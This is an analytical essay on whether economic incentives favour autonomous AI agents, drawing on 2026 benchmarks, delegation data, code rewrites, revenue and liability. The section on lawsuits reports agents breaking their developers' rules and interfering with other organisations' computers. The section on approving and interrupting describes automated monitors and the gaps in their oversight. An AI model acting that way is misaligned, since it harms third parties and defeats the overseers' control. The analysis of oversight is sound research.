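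A fair comparison would give people the same starting money, tools and information as the models, and pay them according to their results. It would also have to account for speed and cost. Claude Fable 5 made nearly ten tool-using turns per simulated day in its best run, and the run cost $265 at its developer's prices. A person would need weeks to examine the company's records as closely, and a manager's salary for those weeks would be many times higher. A very small firm could therefore get better value from a model even if the model was somewhat worse than people at running NovaMind.

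The simulations also leave out much of a chief executive's job. CEO-Bench reduces the product to a single number for quality, so a model can't come up with an idea for a better product. It leaves out security, legal compliance and raising money. The chief executives Porter and Nohria studied spent most of their working time face to face with other people, which none of these simulations includes. The simulations mainly test how well a model analyses and allocates money, the part of the job where one would expect a computer to do best.

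### Successive models

Newer models have done much better in the simulations. In CEO-Bench, the best result from OpenAI's models rose from $33,000 with GPT-5.5 to $11.3 million with GPT-5.6 Sol. The best result from Anthropic's models rose from $71,000 with Claude Opus 4.7 to $2.4 million with Claude Opus 4.8 and $12.6 million with Claude Fable 5. These jumps partly reflect luck, since each figure is the best of three attempts. Early profits also make later growth easier, so a slightly better model can end up with a hundred times as much money.

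Progress on Vending-Bench 2 has been steadier, with the record rising almost linearly by about $822 a month. GPT-5.5 averaged $7,524, GPT-5.6 Sol $9,619 and GPT-6 Astra $15,515. This growth is slower than the exponential growth in METR's time horizons for software tasks, but the two scales measure different things, and a single vending machine has limited sales.

Newer models aren't always better managers. Claude Sonnet 5 had less than a tenth of its starting money left after its best run in CEO-Bench, and in CEO Arena it lost an average of $314,000, far more than the fixed-rule program did. The rising trend covers only the best model at each date, so a firm that buys a cheaper one may get a much worse manager.

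There is no comparable trend for real businesses, because each trial has used a different business, length of time and set of tools. The office shop of 2025 sold to Anthropic's own staff, while in 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 had the harder task of finding customers among strangers, and did so within three days. Faisal reports Andon Labs' conclusion that the best models can't yet run a profitable business alone but are getting close. Andon Labs could test this by repeating MMM-Bench with each new generation of models, letting the businesses run for several months and counting the cost of running the models as an expense.

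## What firms are buying, delegating and holding back

The businesses that AI systems ran in 2026 mostly lost money, and some existed partly for publicity. Ordinary buyers provide a better test of the claim that economic incentives favour building agents. If that claim is right, then as agents improve, firms should spend more on them, let them run longer without supervision and stop approving each action. Firms would provide evidence against it if they tried agents and went back to asking AI for advice, kept approving every step however good an agent's record was, or cut their spending once they had worked out what they were getting for it. Total spending on AI is weak evidence either way, since a firm can spend heavily on chatbots that only answer questions.

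### Half a day's work at OpenAI

OpenAI's researchers hand a growing amount of their work to agents. OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates that in October agents completed without human intervention 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% at writing the code that serves models to users.

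Delegation can save money even if the agent usually fails. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours at $150 an hour, or $450. Describing it to an agent and checking the result takes half an hour, or $75, and running the agent costs $40. If failed attempts are worthless, delegating at October's 46% success rate saves an average of $207 of the researcher's time and costs $115. At March's rate it would have saved only about $104, so the researcher would have done better to work alone. The break-even success rate is about 26%.

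The mix of tasks changed between March and October, so some of the improvement may come from researchers choosing more suitable tasks to delegate. This makes the figures weaker evidence that the models improved, but hardly affects their support for the incentive claim, because people who gain from delegating have a reason to learn what to delegate.

The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models, so an ordinary firm would be much more reluctant to spend that much. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would trade 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents, though the trade was hypothetical.

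Researchers have so far kept most of the strategic decisions. In an earlier report with the same main title, OpenAI found in September that high-level planning made up a minimal share of agents' output. More than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. According to The Rundown AI, researchers still complained in November about agents' research judgement and "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas they discussed from work on the model GPT-6 Astra, but said OpenAI's agent Codex had helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge over AI in ideas.

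Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* tracks how much of the company's AI research and development Claude leads, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. That share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. None of the measured work was fully autonomous. Claude supplied some of the ratings, which is a reason to treat the exact percentage with caution.

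Outside evaluators have examined whether AI is speeding up research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The evaluators think AI assistance probably explains most of the acceleration. But they had no control group, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, so readers have to take much of this on trust.

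### From approving to interrupting

Early in 2026 Anthropic published measurements of how long Claude Code, its agent for programmers, works between one message from the user and the next. The longest stretch in a thousand lasted under 25 minutes in October 2025 and more than 45 minutes by January 2026. The increase was smooth across model releases, which suggests that users were also learning to trust the models they already had.

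The typical turn hardly changed, at about 45 seconds. Most people were therefore still giving an agent small jobs and looking at the results, while a few let it work alone for most of an hour.

By default, Claude Code asks for permission before it acts, but users can switch to automatic approval. New users did so in about 20% of sessions, and users with at least 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. They had moved from approving each step in advance to stepping in when something looked wrong. Part of the difference may be that people who dislike handing over control stop using the product before they become experienced.

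Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while their average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This roughly fits the economic argument, since each check is less valuable when the agent is more reliable.

Anthropic's agents now take too many actions for people to approve each one. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes the system used instead. Software checks actions before agents carry them out. In August 2026 it examined more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 that month. Other software reads the records afterwards and flags about 100,000 conversations a week for closer review, of which about 50 go to a person.

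So people read roughly one flagged conversation in 2,000. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect supervision to persist, could fairly count this as supervision because it combines monitoring with audits, though it falls far short of having a human in the loop. Its value depends on whether the software picks the right 50 conversations. A low rate of blocked actions could mean that agents rarely do anything dangerous or that the software misses it when they do.

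### Two rewrites

Firms have also begun to buy work that they would not have paid people to do. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) explains how Jarred Sumner used agents to translate Bun, his popular program for running and packaging JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Rust's compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had been crashing Bun. Sumner had ruled out having people translate the 535,496 lines of Zig, because he estimated that it would take a small team a full year, with no other improvements to Bun in the meantime.

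The translation took 11 days with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate common patterns, then tried the process on three of the 1,448 files. When he started on the rest, copies of Claude ran commands that interfered with one another's work, so he stopped them, banned those commands and restarted. Eventually 64 copies worked in parallel. For each piece of code, two more copies looked for faults, seeing only the changes and not the reasoning behind them. Bun's test suite, with about a million checks, then showed whether the new program behaved like the old one.

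Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading the agents' output for problems. When he found one, he changed the instructions that had produced the faulty code and left the agents to redo it. The computing cost about $165,000 at list prices, according to Willison (2026). If the alternative was a small team of four engineers working for a year at $250,000 each, it would have cost $1 million.

Speed mattered as well as cost. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how a team used to estimate nine months for a rewrite, but could take more than two years because colleagues kept adding features to the old program that the team then had to copy. A rewrite that takes 11 days leaves little time for the old program to change.

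GitHub, a Microsoft company that hosts software projects, similarly used coding agents to rewrite the harness behind its Copilot agent in Rust. *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) reports that the agents wrote most of the more than 800,000 lines in about 14.5 weeks, for roughly $120,000. Engineer Stephen Toub drove the project, and his colleagues reviewed the work and built some of the connecting software, though headlines credited him alone. Nobody read all 800,000 lines. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that GitHub divided the change into 128 batches and kept releasing new versions throughout. Toub (2026) writes in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* that a rewrite of this size "wasn't affordable before agents".

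Both cases come from companies that sell coding agents. Anthropic has owned Bun since December 2025, and GitHub used Copilot to rewrite Copilot. Firms also rarely publish long accounts of rewrites that failed. However, *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) lists Shopify, X and Discord among the companies now replacing large parts of their software, and none of the three mainly sells coding agents.

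Rewriting a program suits an agent unusually well because the old version specifies almost exactly what the new one should do, and tests can check the result within minutes. Catalini and colleagues would describe this work as easy to verify. A firm has no comparable tests for a new product or for a decision about which products to drop.

### Revenue, prices and everybody else

Customers are paying AI developers a great deal. Anthropic's run-rate revenue, which projects recent revenue over a full year, was about $81 billion at the end of October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports* that the company's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion and that it made an adjusted profit.

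Those figures cover the whole company, including revenue from people who only chat with Claude. Anthropic last reported its coding agent separately in February, when it put Claude Code's run rate at more than $2.5 billion out of $14 billion, or about 18%. That share excluded agents that other firms build on Claude, and it may be quite different now. Anthropic has also committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, which is eleven times its $81 billion run rate. Anthropic warns in the same filing that growth may slow sharply, according to Ehsan (2026) in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run Rate*. The commitments reflect the demand Anthropic expects, which may not materialise.

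Outside the AI companies, people use agents much more cautiously. The Next Web's *OpenAI says nearly all its employees have switched from chatbots* reports that almost 98% of OpenAI's employees use Codex, up from about 40% in August 2025, and notes that OpenAI supplied every number. According to Vaughan's (2026) summary of the company's data for a week in June 2026, about 64% of individual customers and 67% of customers in organisations never ran two agents at once, compared with 11% of OpenAI's own workers.

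The gap is also wide among paying firms. OpenAI reports that in the companies that use AI most, 21% of weekly users have plugins, which connect an agent to company data and tools. The figure is 9% at typical firms and 95% at OpenAI itself. OpenAI sees this as a sign of how much demand is still to come. But a typical firm may never want to delegate as much as OpenAI, whose staff are experts, pay nothing for their agents and do a lot of work that a program can check.

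Falling prices should narrow the gap. Epoch AI (2026) estimates in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months.

Cheaper computing makes human review a larger share of a job's cost, just as faster computing makes it a larger share of the time. If an agent's work costs $10 and the review costs $5, a 13-fold fall in the price of the agent's work raises the review's share from a third to 87%. That gives firms another reason to drop the review. In practice, many buyers spend the savings on more capable models or more work. Emberson reports in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued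 at list prices, has recently doubled about every month.

### More code, slightly more software

Heavy use doesn't prove that firms are getting much in return. In a study MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads.

One possible explanation is Amdahl's law. Suppose coding took up 36% of the time needed for a release, and design, testing, review and deciding what to build took up the rest. If agents made coding 2.8 times as fast and nothing else changed, the speed-up would be 1/(0.64 + 0.36/2.8) = 1.3, or 30% more releases. Another explanation is that much of the extra code wasn't worth writing. Firms have a reason to let agents take over more of the process if people are the bottleneck, but to buy less of the code if it is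 useless.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), by He and colleagues (not the YC-Bench team), followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer did double, and the share that the firm later reversed didn't rise. This is only weak evidence against the useless-code explanation, because developers who must produce twice as many changes can make each one smaller, and a pointless feature that works is unlikely to be reversed.

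Epoch AI's study of 41 main contributors to the public code of Codex has the same problem. It asked language models to estimate how long each change would have taken an experienced engineer working without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, contributors made changes estimated at more than 24 hours of work on 8% of their working days, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats these estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because the engineers would have built less without AI.

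Checking can also use up the time that an agent saves. Andrew Hall, a professor at Stanford's business school, asked Claude Code to update a paper on voting by mail he had published five years earlier. The agent collected new data, ran the analysis and drafted a paper with little prompting. Hall then hired a graduate student to audit it by hand. Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) reports that the student found missing data and several other errors. Hall still thought the result was remarkable. The update would not have existed without the agent, but he would have been unwise to publish it without the audit.

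### Cancelled projects

In June 2025 Gartner, which sells advice to companies that buy technology, made a widely repeated forecast that firms would cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear value or poor control of risks. Gartner had polled 3,412 people at one of its webinars that January, and 19% said their organisation had invested significantly in agents. It also complained that many suppliers were relabelling chatbots and older automation as agents, so some of the projects it expected firms to cancel may never have involved an agent.

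In a 2025 survey by S&P Global Market Intelligence, a research business, 42% of about 1,000 respondents in North America and Europe said their company had already abandoned most of its AI projects, up from 17% the year before. These figures cover all kinds of AI, not just agents. Both surveys predate the models that could finish half a day's work unaided, so neither is a good guide to how firms judge agents at the end of 2026.

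The incentive can be strong even if firms cancel many of their projects. If a firm spends $100,000 on each of ten trials and cancels nine, a single success that saves $1.5 million a year pays for all ten within a year. The surveys would weaken the incentive claim much more if firms that cancelled a project didn't want to try again with a better model. In that case, spending on agents should level off even as the agents improve, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures don't show this so far.

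### Lawsuits, delays and locked doors

In the second half of 2026, the harm from letting agents act became much more visible. Agents under test had broken rules set by their developers, and some had interfered with other organisations' computers or websites. On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the harm was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. If California wins, developers will be liable for more of the damage their agents do, and the next developer sued will find it harder to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

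Developers have also held back voluntarily. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in the summer. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for companies to slow down and for mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). In October Anthropic suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations. At the end of November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, though he said no incident had prompted the delay.

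Microsoft's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, published in September, proposes a lasting restriction by ranking human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model would have to accept being shut down, and to fail at a task rather than work around a rule. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

Systems that adopt these measures are still agents rather than tools. A system that follows Microsoft's draft still places orders and changes code, but it stops when it can't continue without breaking a rule. Customers may even prefer this, because a purchasing manager would rather have a few unfinished orders than have to explain a fraudulent one to an auditor.

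Suppose an agent saves a firm $50 per job but has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing $1 million of damage, which averages $100 per job. A more restricted agent stops more often and saves only $45, but its chance of doing the same damage is 1 in 100,000, which averages $10 per job. If the firm bears only 1% of the damage, it gains $49 per job from the first agent and $44.90 from the second, so it buys the first. If it bears all the damage, it loses $50 per job with the first and gains $35 with the second, so it buys the second. Full liability would stop the firm from buying either agent only if the restricted one's damage averaged more than $45 per job.

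OpenAI's experience fits this pattern. In August it restricted Astra, its most capable model at the time, to more secure computers because of early evidence that it might have critical abilities in hacking. Over the following week, the computing power that OpenAI gave to reinforcement learning on models of Astra's class fell by another 59.2%, according to OpenAI. But the amount given to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that the total fell by only about 2%.

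One week at one company is a small sample, and a rule that covered every model would leave less room for substitution. The delay at Anthropic didn't cover every kind of research either, since smaller experiments continued. The AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

OpenAI's pause does not seem to have reversed the trend towards handing more work to AI. In mid-August, shortly after the pause, the company's median researcher was using a little over $600 of AI a day. By October, with tighter security and closer monitoring in place, that had risen to $2,400.
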